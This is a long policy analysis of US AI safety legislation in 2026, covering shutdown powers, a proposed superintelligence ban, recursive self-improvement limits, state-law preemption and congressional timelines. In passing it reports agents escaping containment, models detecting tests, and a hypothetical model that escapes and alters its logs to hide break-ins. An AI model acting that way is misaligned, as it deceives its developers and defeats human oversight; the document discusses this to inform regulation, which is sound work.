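Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, objected that the kill switch bill would let the government turn off AI "on a whim". This overstates the secretary's power, because the bill requires an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But the worry is reasonable, because the secretary serves the president and the bill's definitions are loose enough to give a determined official a pretext for a shutdown.

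Suppose that a week before an election, a popular chatbot keeps telling voters that the president's claims about the economy are false. The secretary declares that the chatbot is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend and orders a shutdown on Monday morning. The developer says that it intended the chatbot to give accurate answers, and petitions by Wednesday morning. The secretary can wait until the following Monday, the day before the election, to respond.

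The bill does not require the developer to wait for the secretary's answer before going to court, where it could ask the judges to suspend the order quickly. They might well do so, because the government would be interfering with speech just before an election. But the bill sets no deadline for the court and does not require the secretary to show the developer any evidence.

Two changes would help a great deal. The law could require the secretary to give the company the evidence along with the order, and to show any classified parts only to the judges. The order could also expire after, say, seven days unless a court extended it. Officials could still stop a runaway model within minutes, but they would soon have to justify the order to judges who are independent of the president.

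The Senate's Hawley–Blumenthal bill might offer better protection, depending on when courts could intervene. It would not let the energy secretary ban a model for giving unwelcome answers, but the secretary could repeatedly demand a disfavored company's secrets. Refusing would cost the company at least $1 million a day.

Opponents of new shutdown powers also have to account for the export control law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. The Lieu–Moran bill has a clearer trigger, but it would not stop officials from using the export law again. Unless Congress also limited that law, a president could use it to avoid the bill's safeguards.

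Misusing the power could also make accidents harder to detect. Companies would report incidents to the same department that could shut them down. If executives expected unfair treatment, they would have a reason to decide that a borderline incident did not need to be reported.

### Whether the agencies have the staff

Each of the three proposals relies on a different department. The Commerce Department already had AI safety researchers. The Energy Department runs national laboratories with experience of classified work, so they are well suited to testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. CISA has expertise in defending networks, but judging whether a model has hidden its intentions requires different skills.

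The Lieu–Moran bill would give CISA a lot of work without authorizing any money for it. The agency would have to write its first rules in 90 days, judge incidents, inspect companies and answer an appeal within five days. It would also have to consult the commerce secretary, which would help because CISA could borrow the Commerce Department's researchers, but they would probably be busy with the same incident.

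The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not authorize money for its program either. The Energy Department would have to build a testing program within 90 days and match the skill of sophisticated attackers, but it would have up to 360 days after enactment to recommend any extra funding needed for permanent oversight.

An understaffed agency might miss a dangerous model, or it might order a shutdown because none of its staff could tell whether a company's explanation was true. Congress could reduce both risks by funding one expert testing team that all three departments shared. Developers would also no longer have to give the same weights to several agencies, each of which would have to keep them secure.

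## Drafting a pause or a ban

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wanted to stop companies from building more capable models, which disclosure rules and shutdown orders would still allow. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on September 23, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it.

They had announced the bill on September 3, five days before Jacob Coxon's post, so they were not reacting to him. They cited the Hugging Face attack in their announcement, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted.

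### What the bill would outlaw

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

Whether a model meets the first definition depends largely on how officials count tasks. Diagnosing illness could count as one task or ten thousand, so a model might beat people at "most" tasks on one list but not on another. The second definition is hard to test directly.

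The sponsors appear to have narrowed the first definition before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some models on sale in 2026 arguably did already. Accounts of the later text mention only systems that exceed human performance.

The bill would also ban systems on the way to superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe traits that include the ability to:

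- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

One trait is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

The word "possess" extends the ban well beyond the big developers. A hospital that downloaded a capable open-weight model to summarize patient records could be breaking the law if the model was also good at hacking. The list could also cover some fairly harmless programs. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, so its owner would have to argue that this ability could not lead to superintelligence.

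### The pause and the new department

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. It would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, but it adds duties instead of halting development. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would apply to far more than the next generation of models.

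The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reported. This could take a long time. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its agencies had joined it by the following March, but those agencies already existed. An AI department would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulated.

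"Fully staffed" is also a strange condition, because large departments nearly always have vacancies. A president who wanted AI to advance would have a reason to fill the posts quickly, and a Congress that wanted a longer pause could withhold the money for salaries. A better draft would name the rules the department must finish and require Congress to vote again if the department missed a deadline.

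After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar also said the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

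It is hard to remove a model's ability to help with AI research because that ability comes largely from writing good code and reasoning well about experiments, and customers pay for the same skills. A developer might be able to train the model to refuse research requests, but it would probably still have the underlying ability, which someone else could recover.

### Penalties and support

People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, the September 3 summary proposed a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

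Reason reported that criminal liability would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A manager who read in a test report that a model might be able to automate AI research and deployed the model without checking could be guilty even if she hoped the report was wrong.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Their support is weak evidence of what most of their colleagues wanted.

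Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had supported the kill switch bill, would not endorse this one. He said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

News reports on the bill named no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that could not agree on much weaker rules. The Senate version, S. 5493, had not become law by early December, and there appears to be no public record of a committee taking it up.

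### Banning recursive self-improvement

In November, Casar began to promote a smaller measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In a podcast interview released on November 11, he proposed a "skinny bill" to ban RSI until people had "better control on the situation". He called the bill "a really important priority" for the new Congress and said it might attract Republicans.

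In the Senate, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, raised the idea in a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland about the race for majority leader. He said senators should "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement" to stop AI systems from "autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control them". He also suggested a select committee on AI (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026).

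The worry is that AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company could run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They could improve training methods and software without waiting for new chip factories. Each improvement would make the automated researchers better, but good ideas would also become harder to find. If the first effect were stronger, progress would keep speeding up, and a safety team or a government might have only weeks to respond to changes that used to take years.

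A ban on recursive self-improvement would be narrower than a ban on superintelligence, and it would take effect earlier, while people could still enforce it. But neither Casar nor Hickenlooper had said exactly what would be illegal. When an interviewer asked Casar how the ban would work, he referred to his bill with Sanders. Reason found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

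### Where a ban could draw the line

The definition is difficult because AI companies already use AI to build AI. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

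Google DeepMind's statements show how hard "recursive self-improvement" is to define. In October, the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its top executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. If the company were prosecuted for recursive self-improvement, its lawyers would cite the October report to rebut the interview.

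Congress could try to limit the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic would have exceeded a 25 percent limit in August. But companies could easily manipulate this share. A company with 26 AI-led projects out of 100 could get back under the limit by starting five small projects led by people. The limit would also miss a single AI-led project that redesigned the company's next model, because it would count as only one project.

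A rule against AI working without human approval would more closely match Hickenlooper's concern about AI advancing "autonomously". It would prohibit a group of agents from working unsupervised overnight to change a model's training code, retrain the model and put it to work on the next version. But it would allow the same agents to do this if an engineer clicked "approve" each morning.

An engineer's click to approve a code change might mean very little. Anthropic said that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who used to contribute 100 lines a day would now be responsible for more than 4,500, and could not read them all carefully. Requiring approval for every code change would therefore add a lot of paperwork but little control. It would make more sense to require it for a few major decisions, such as starting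 a large training run or letting a new model do research.

Congress could also cap the computing power a company uses for automated AI research. Data centers keep usage records that inspectors could check, and a cap would cover the largest efforts even if a manager had approved them. But the agents' methods will probably become more efficient, so a fixed cap would allow more research every year. Inspectors would also have to distinguish AI research from other work on the same machines, such as testing possible drugs.

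The three limits would give different answers in these cases:

| Case | AI leads more than 25% of research | No person approves the training run | Automated research exceeds a computing cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in August, by its own estimate | Illegal | Probably legal, because people supervised the work | Depends on the cap |
| Agents retrain a small model overnight at a company where people lead nearly all research | Legal | Illegal | Legal |
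| One huge AI-led project, with a manager approving each run | Legal | Legal | Illegal |

A workable bill would probably combine the last two. It could require a company to get a license for automated research above a certain amount of computing power, and require a named person to approve each major step. This would regulate recursive self-improvement more than ban it, but officials could tell whether a company had broken the rule.

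Any of these limits could also restrict automated research on making AI safer. Companies could abuse an exemption for safety work, because some of that work also makes models more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways but also makes it a better research assistant.

### The case for stopping

Nobody knows how to guarantee control of a system smarter than people. Evan Hubinger had admitted that Anthropic had no plan for this, and OpenAI had failed to contain much weaker agents in July. Sanders told reporters that "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", it was irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

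A pause based on computing power also has a practical advantage over testing, because officials can enforce it knowing only how large a training run is. Testers have to recognize a dangerous model, which is difficult when models can detect a test. The permanent ban lacks the pause's advantage, because somebody would still have to decide whether a system was superintelligent.

Several company leaders had said they would like to go slower, including Dario Amodei, who called for a slowdown again in September. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to a March release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A federal law could meet his condition about other companies, at least for American ones.

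*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if they could not operate their technology safely. The sponsors said no company had taken meaningful steps to act on these promises. This was a little harsh on OpenAI, which had said in August that it would slow work on Astra, but each company still decided for itself when its promise applied. Casar said that letting companies set safety rules based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

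These arguments support a temporary pause better than a permanent ban. A draft of Sanders's March data center bill, posted by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Sanders–Casar ban has no such condition, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it, even if researchers solved the control problem.

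### The case against

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier developers already have. Its best evidence is the statement in the sponsors' press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits.

The sponsors could reply that these models are dangerous and that the bill is meant to ban them, although Casar also said that it would not pause all AI systems, and he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Read literally, the bill would probably take the chatbots that constituents use every day off the market, and members would need to know that before voting on it. Congress could fix this by exempting existing models from the ban on precursor traits, or by setting a measurable level for each trait.

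Developers in other countries could also continue during an American pause, and the best Chinese public model was about three months behind. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department's help, but the American pause would begin whether or not one had been reached.

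Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported a bill in Britain with a similar aim. Ro Khanna wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". But the president would have to lead any negotiations, and Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

An agreement would also need verification. Inspectors could plausibly check a pause on large training runs, because those need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Checking a ban on recursive self-improvement would be much harder. Agents doing AI research can run in the same data centers and on the same chips as agents answering customers' emails, so inspectors would need to see what the computers were doing. Governments and companies would be reluctant to allow that, since it could expose their secrets.

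The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly helpful. A country needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and inspectors can measure both. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they have many legitimate uses, and a finished model can be copied.

### Sanders's December speech

In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). His statement had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, and Trump was not inclined to do so.

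No public text of Casar's skinny bill appears to have existed by then. He and Sanders would also have to reintroduce their larger bill in January, which would give them a chance to define recursive self-improvement.

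## Settling what happens to state AI laws

Three states had already passed laws for frontier developers, and supporters of a similar federal law disagreed about whether it should override them. Bullock, for example, supported the June draft's safety duties but objected to how much state law it would displace.

This displacement is called preemption. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can override state rules. The broadest option is full preemption, which permanently stops states from making their own rules on a subject. Food companies, for example, print one federal nutrition label because states may not require a different one. Congress can also preempt state laws for a fixed number of years, or set a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor of $7.25 an hour, and many states require employers to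 pay more.

Preemption does not determine how good the federal rules are. Congress could replace state laws with stricter duties, weaker ones or none at all.

### The three state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois largely followed it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws base oversight on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

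| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main group covered | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
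| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a report with each new model and reporting incidents. Developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

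Illinois has the same 24-hour rule. Its ordinary incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Its main addition is the audit, which begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

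New York had opened registration for large developers by November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But of the three laws, only California's was in force in early December.

Illinois also preempted its own cities. Its frontier AI law reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago cannot write its own frontier rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

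### The 2025 moratorium and Trump's executive order

Congress had already rejected the bluntest form of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that would have set no federal safety rules for frontier developers in return. Ted Cruz championed the moratorium in 2025, and supporters put it in a large budget bill. Maria Cantwell helped lead the effort to remove it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

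President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the executive order he signed on December 11, 2025. The order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the federal broadband grant money left over after they had paid to build their networks.

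An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force could ask a judge to strike one down, but it would need a legal ground, such as a conflict with an existing federal statute or an unconstitutional burden on trade between states. Without a federal law on frontier AI, a conflict would be hard to show. The threat to withhold grants was more immediate, since a governor who planned to spend leftover broadband money on computer classes might hesitate to sign an AI bill.

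Several governors signed state AI bills anyway. New York's Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act the same month, and JB Pritzker of Illinois approved SB 315 in July. In Connecticut, Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked for a veto.

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which the order could not achieve. This was hard for supporters of safety rules to accept. The administration wanted state laws gone, but Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted in June that the White House was skeptical of strict federal requirements on companies.

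### The June draft

The June draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI. For example, a state could have banned landlords from using a biased model to screen tenants, but could not have told the model's developer how to train it.

Roll Call reported that Trahan's office expected the affected laws to include California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, a California law on marking AI-generated content. The office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning that federal law would impose similar duties and state attorneys general would help enforce them.

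The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could preempt all three frontier laws. Companies would still have had duties, but the states could not have strengthened them until the three years ended.

Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state.

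A time limit gives Congress a reason to revisit the subject and gives companies some certainty in the meantime. But three years is a long time in AI. A three-year ban that began when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would have lasted until March 2026, a few months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A state that noticed a gap in the federal rules in the first month would have had to wait almost three years to fill it.

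### The FRONTIER Act

The July bill narrowed the preemption to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. On those subjects, no state could "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The bill exempted state laws on children's safety and on state governments' own use of AI, as well as general laws that do not target AI developers.

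California's laws on training data and AI-generated content would therefore probably survive, unless the state used them to get information about catastrophic risks. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because the three subjects cover what a company must disclose, not whether it may fire someone. The federal bill has no whistleblower protections, so an engineer in San Francisco could be safer reporting her employer than an engineer in a state without a similar law.

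The word "new" makes it unclear what would happen to the existing frontier laws. It could mean obligations that states create after the federal bill passes, which would leave SB 53 and the other two in place. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, describes it as taking precedence over "new state laws". But "new" could also mean anything beyond what federal law requires. The clause bans states from enforcing rules as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports this second reading, saying the clause is aimed at statutes like the three frontier laws. Congress could settle the question by naming the laws or giving a cutoff date.

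The clause also covers more developers than the federal duties that would replace state law. Those duties apply only to general-purpose models above the computing threshold, but the preemption protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a small company used a thousandth of that computing power to train a specialized model that designs viruses, federal law would not require the company to disclose anything about catastrophic risk, and no state could require it to.

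Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises a similar worry about patients and consumers. The bill's wording gives that worry some support, because it defines incident reporting to include any "material failure of a safety mitigation" involving an AI model and doesn't mention catastrophe. The developer of a hospital's dosing model could therefore argue that a state may not require it to report dangerous errors.

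The group also objected that the preemption had no end date and would begin at once, while the federal system of outside evaluators would take years to build. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned in June that preemption is quick to enact, but that the methods and qualified assessors federal rules depend on do not exist yet. The simplest solution is to keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty starts.

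The Senate bill that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating would reportedly override state laws too. Its text was unpublished, so nobody outside the talks could say which laws it would override or for how long.

### The move to a federal floor

According to Trahan's November 19 summary, her revised bill changed the clause to "floor preemption". State laws that protect the public more than the federal bill does would remain in force, Broadband Breakfast reported.

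The SAFE AI Act outline, released the same day, took the same approach. Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Maloy's support suggests that Republicans who dislike federal regulation may also dislike Washington overruling their own legislatures.

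A bill that sets a federal floor would have to explain how to decide which law is more protective. A state might require reports within 48 hours but only for incidents that injure someone, while federal law allows 72 hours and also covers near misses. The state deadline is shorter, but the state rule covers fewer incidents. The simplest solution is to let a state enforce any rule that a company can obey without breaking the federal one. In this example, the company could obey both by sending the state its report a day before the federal deadline.

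### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued in July that a single national standard would protect the public without slowing American innovation. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored their bill, wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Obernolte's office. The White House and the industry also presented a national standard as part of keeping America's lead in AI.

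State laws form a patchwork if one counts every kind of AI law. By CCIA's count, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. But only three states had comprehensive laws on frontier AI, all based on the same template. A company that can meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can also meet California's 15-day deadline.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue that he expected from businesses adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and has little bearing on frontier laws, because a rule about how soon OpenAI must report an escaped model to Illinois is unlikely to affect whether other businesses adopt AI.

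The argument about China is also weak against reporting rules. It would be much stronger against a rule requiring state approval before every release, because a delay in one large state could delay the model nationwide.

That possibility points to a better argument for preemption. A frontier model is offered nationwide, and its developer will usually change its practices everywhere to satisfy the strictest large state. California legislators would then be setting rules for Texans, who cannot vote them out. A federal agency could also use classified information that state officials rarely see, and could require developers to report to a single office with the staff to understand their reports.

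These are good reasons for Congress to write a strong national law, but less persuasive reasons to remove state laws before it does, or to replace them with something weaker.

### The case for keeping state laws

Twenty organizations made that objection in their September 16 letter to Thune, Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate. They included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The individual signatories included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

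In the letter, which ARI published, the groups demanded that the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards and that independent evaluators examine advanced models before companies deploy them, even internally. They also demanded that Congress set "a strong floor" while leaving states free to add to it, and wrote that lawmakers should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

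Calling the state laws strong overstated what they do. None of the three gives officials a general power to set safety standards or requires companies to pass an independent test before release, so they fall short of the letter's first two demands. California's law is a compromise that came after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The July federal bill was tougher than the state laws in several respects, including its daily fines and emergency power to suspend a model.

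The main advantage of the state laws was that states had already passed them, while Congress had stalled on AI for years. Carson described state lawmakers as a backstop for when Congress stalls. States can also correct mistakes sooner than Congress can. Illinois lawmakers saw that California had not required audits, and they required them within a year.

California's early experience with SB 53 could also help Congress. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in carrying out the law matter for AI governance across the country and abroad. Preemption in 2027 would end that experiment after barely a year.

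States could reduce duplicate paperwork without Congress preempting their laws. SB 53 allows California's emergency services office to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least about as strict. If New York and Illinois did the same, a developer could satisfy all three states and the federal government with one report to the Commerce Department. A state could still add burdensome requirements later, which is the risk companies most want Congress to remove.

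### The hypothetical escape under state law

Suppose the hypothetical model's developer discovers the weekend escape at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, when all three state laws are in force. New York and Illinois would require a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and California by Tuesday, January 26.

However, the reporting rules apply only if the escape counts as a critical safety incident, and it might not. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death or injury. In California, for example, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt in this case, so the developer might not have to report it to any of the three states.

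The state laws cover a model that deceives its developer, in much the same terms as the FRONTIER Act. The table assumes that the model altered its logs to hide the break-ins, in which case the developer would probably have to report it.

| Federal option | State incident reports | Illinois audit from 2028 | Federal incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | All three due | Stays | None |
| Moratorium like the one in 2025 | None | Blocked | None |
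| June draft | Probably blocked for three years | Probably blocked for three years | Within 15 days, if this is loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act, if it covers existing state laws | None | Blocked | Within 72 hours, once Commerce can receive reports |
| FRONTIER Act, if it covers only later state laws | All three due | Stays | Within 72 hours, once Commerce can receive reports |
| Trahan's November floor | Due where state law is more protective | Stays if more protective | Deadline not published |
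| SAFE AI Act | Stronger state duties stay | Stays if stronger | Deadline not published |

The June draft left out deception by a model, so the altered logs would not have helped. The lawyers would again be arguing about whether the company had lost control.

The July bill gives a better result in the long run. It does not require an injury for loss of control, so it might cover the escape even if the model had not tampered with its logs. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the report, so New York could still learn about the escape after losing its own reporting law.

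The bill could leave a gap in reporting during its first few months. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a way to receive reports, so if the president had signed the bill on January 4, a week before the escape, the department would have until early July. Under the broader reading of "new", the state duties would already be gone, and the developer could have no working federal channel for its report. A floor would avoid this gap because New York's and Illinois's deadlines would still apply on Thursday wherever those laws were more protective.

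## Getting a bill to a vote

After sponsors agree on a text, they still need congressional leaders to schedule a vote. The House planned to vote from the evening of Monday, September 14, to Thursday, September 17. Its ordinary rules do not let a bill go from committee to passage that quickly, but its leaders can set most of those rules aside.

### Counting the days

Suppose a committee chair had waited until September 14 to announce a markup of a safety bill introduced in July. House rules normally require three days' notice, not counting weekends. Once the committee approves the bill, members have two working days to write their views for the committee's report. The full House then gets 72 hours to read the report. Meanwhile, the Rules Committee, which the Speaker effectively controls, writes the resolution that sets the terms of debate.

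Senate leaders can take up a House bill without sending it to a committee, after a short wait. If opponents refuse to let the debate start, 16 senators must sign a request to end debate on whether to take up the bill. The vote on that request comes two days later and needs 60 senators. If it passes, opponents can still delay the bill for up to 30 more hours. Supporters may have to repeat these steps to end debate on the bill itself.

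| Step | Earliest date |
|---|---|
| Chair announces the markup | Monday, September 14 |
| Committee approves the bill | Thursday, September 17 |
| Committee files its report | Monday, September 21 |
| House passes the bill | Thursday, September 24 |
| Senate leader tries to take it up | Monday, September 28 |
| Senators vote to end debate on taking it up | Wednesday, September 30 |
| Senate takes it up | Thursday, October 1 |
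| Senators vote to end debate on the bill | Monday, October 5 |
| Senate passes the bill | Tuesday, October 6 |

On this timeline, the House would have passed the bill a week after its last planned day in session. The Senate would also have run out of time, since it planned to meet only through October 2, according to Roll Call's *House plans quick September exit* (2026). Even that timeline is optimistic, because it assumes that only one House committee has to act, that the Senate changes nothing and that 60 senators support the bill.

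Starting earlier would not quite have solved the problem. If the chair had sent the notice on September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon's post, the committee could have met on September 14, but the 72 hours for reading the report would have lasted until Saturday, September 19.

House leaders partly caused the shortage of time by canceling session weeks planned for later in the month. September 24 probably fell in one of those weeks.

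Republican leaders could also have shortened the process. A committee can agree to meet on less notice, and the Rules Committee can propose waiving the 72-hour requirement. With enough votes, leaders could have held a markup on Monday, written the terms of debate on Tuesday and passed the bill on Wednesday. Members would have had little time to fix the bill's mistakes. That is a reasonable objection, but a weaker one for the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill, whose texts had been public since July.

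### The faster routes

Congress often passes bills without going through every ordinary step. Each shortcut requires broad agreement, a lot of signatures or help from someone powerful.

| Route | What it needs | Main difficulty for an AI safety bill |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the rules, in the House | The Speaker's cooperation and two-thirds of those voting | Mike Johnson did not want a vote |
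| Unanimous consent, mainly in the Senate | No objection from any senator | One opponent is enough to stop it |
| Discharge petition, in the House | 218 signatures, after 30 legislative days in committee | The main House bills were too new |
| Attachment to a must-pass bill | Support from the people negotiating that bill | They can drop it to protect the larger bill |

Suspension of the rules limits debate to 40 minutes and prevents members from proposing amendments on the floor. It suits bills that hardly anyone opposes. If all 432 members in September had voted, the required two-thirds would have been 288 votes, for example all 213 Democrats and 75 Republicans. A modest reporting requirement might have got that many. A bill that also overrode state laws would have had more trouble.

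Unanimous consent is even faster, but Ted Cruz showed its weakness on September 29 when he blocked Mark Warner's safety bill by objecting.

A discharge petition lets a majority of the House force a vote on a bill without the consent of its committee or the Speaker. Members can use one only after the bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee. The brief meetings without votes that the House holds during a recess count as legislative days, but the House had probably met on far fewer than 30 days between July 23, when members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill, and September 14.

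The petition was a more realistic option for the weeks after the election. If every Democrat had signed one for the FRONTIER Act, supporters would have needed five Republican signatures, and three Republicans already sponsored the bill. But signing a petition against one's own Speaker takes more nerve than sponsoring a bill. Supporters would also have had to wait at least seven more legislative days before calling up the bill, and success in the House would not have helped them in the Senate.

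### Asking the House to stay

Anna Paulina Luna, the Florida Republican who called for a special session on September 9, had no power to summon one. The president and congressional leaders can call Congress back, but President Trump and Johnson both opposed rushing into new rules. The House was about to return anyway, so supporters of a law mainly needed it to stay in session.

By September 11, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, had drafted a letter asking Johnson to keep the House in session until Congress "advances meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". Three other Democrats, George Whitesides, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu, had also signed it, and its backers were still seeking more signatures, Axios reported.

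Congress can "advance" a bill without passing it, so a committee vote might have been enough to meet the request. Because the House was going to be away until November 9, even a committee vote could have saved two months.

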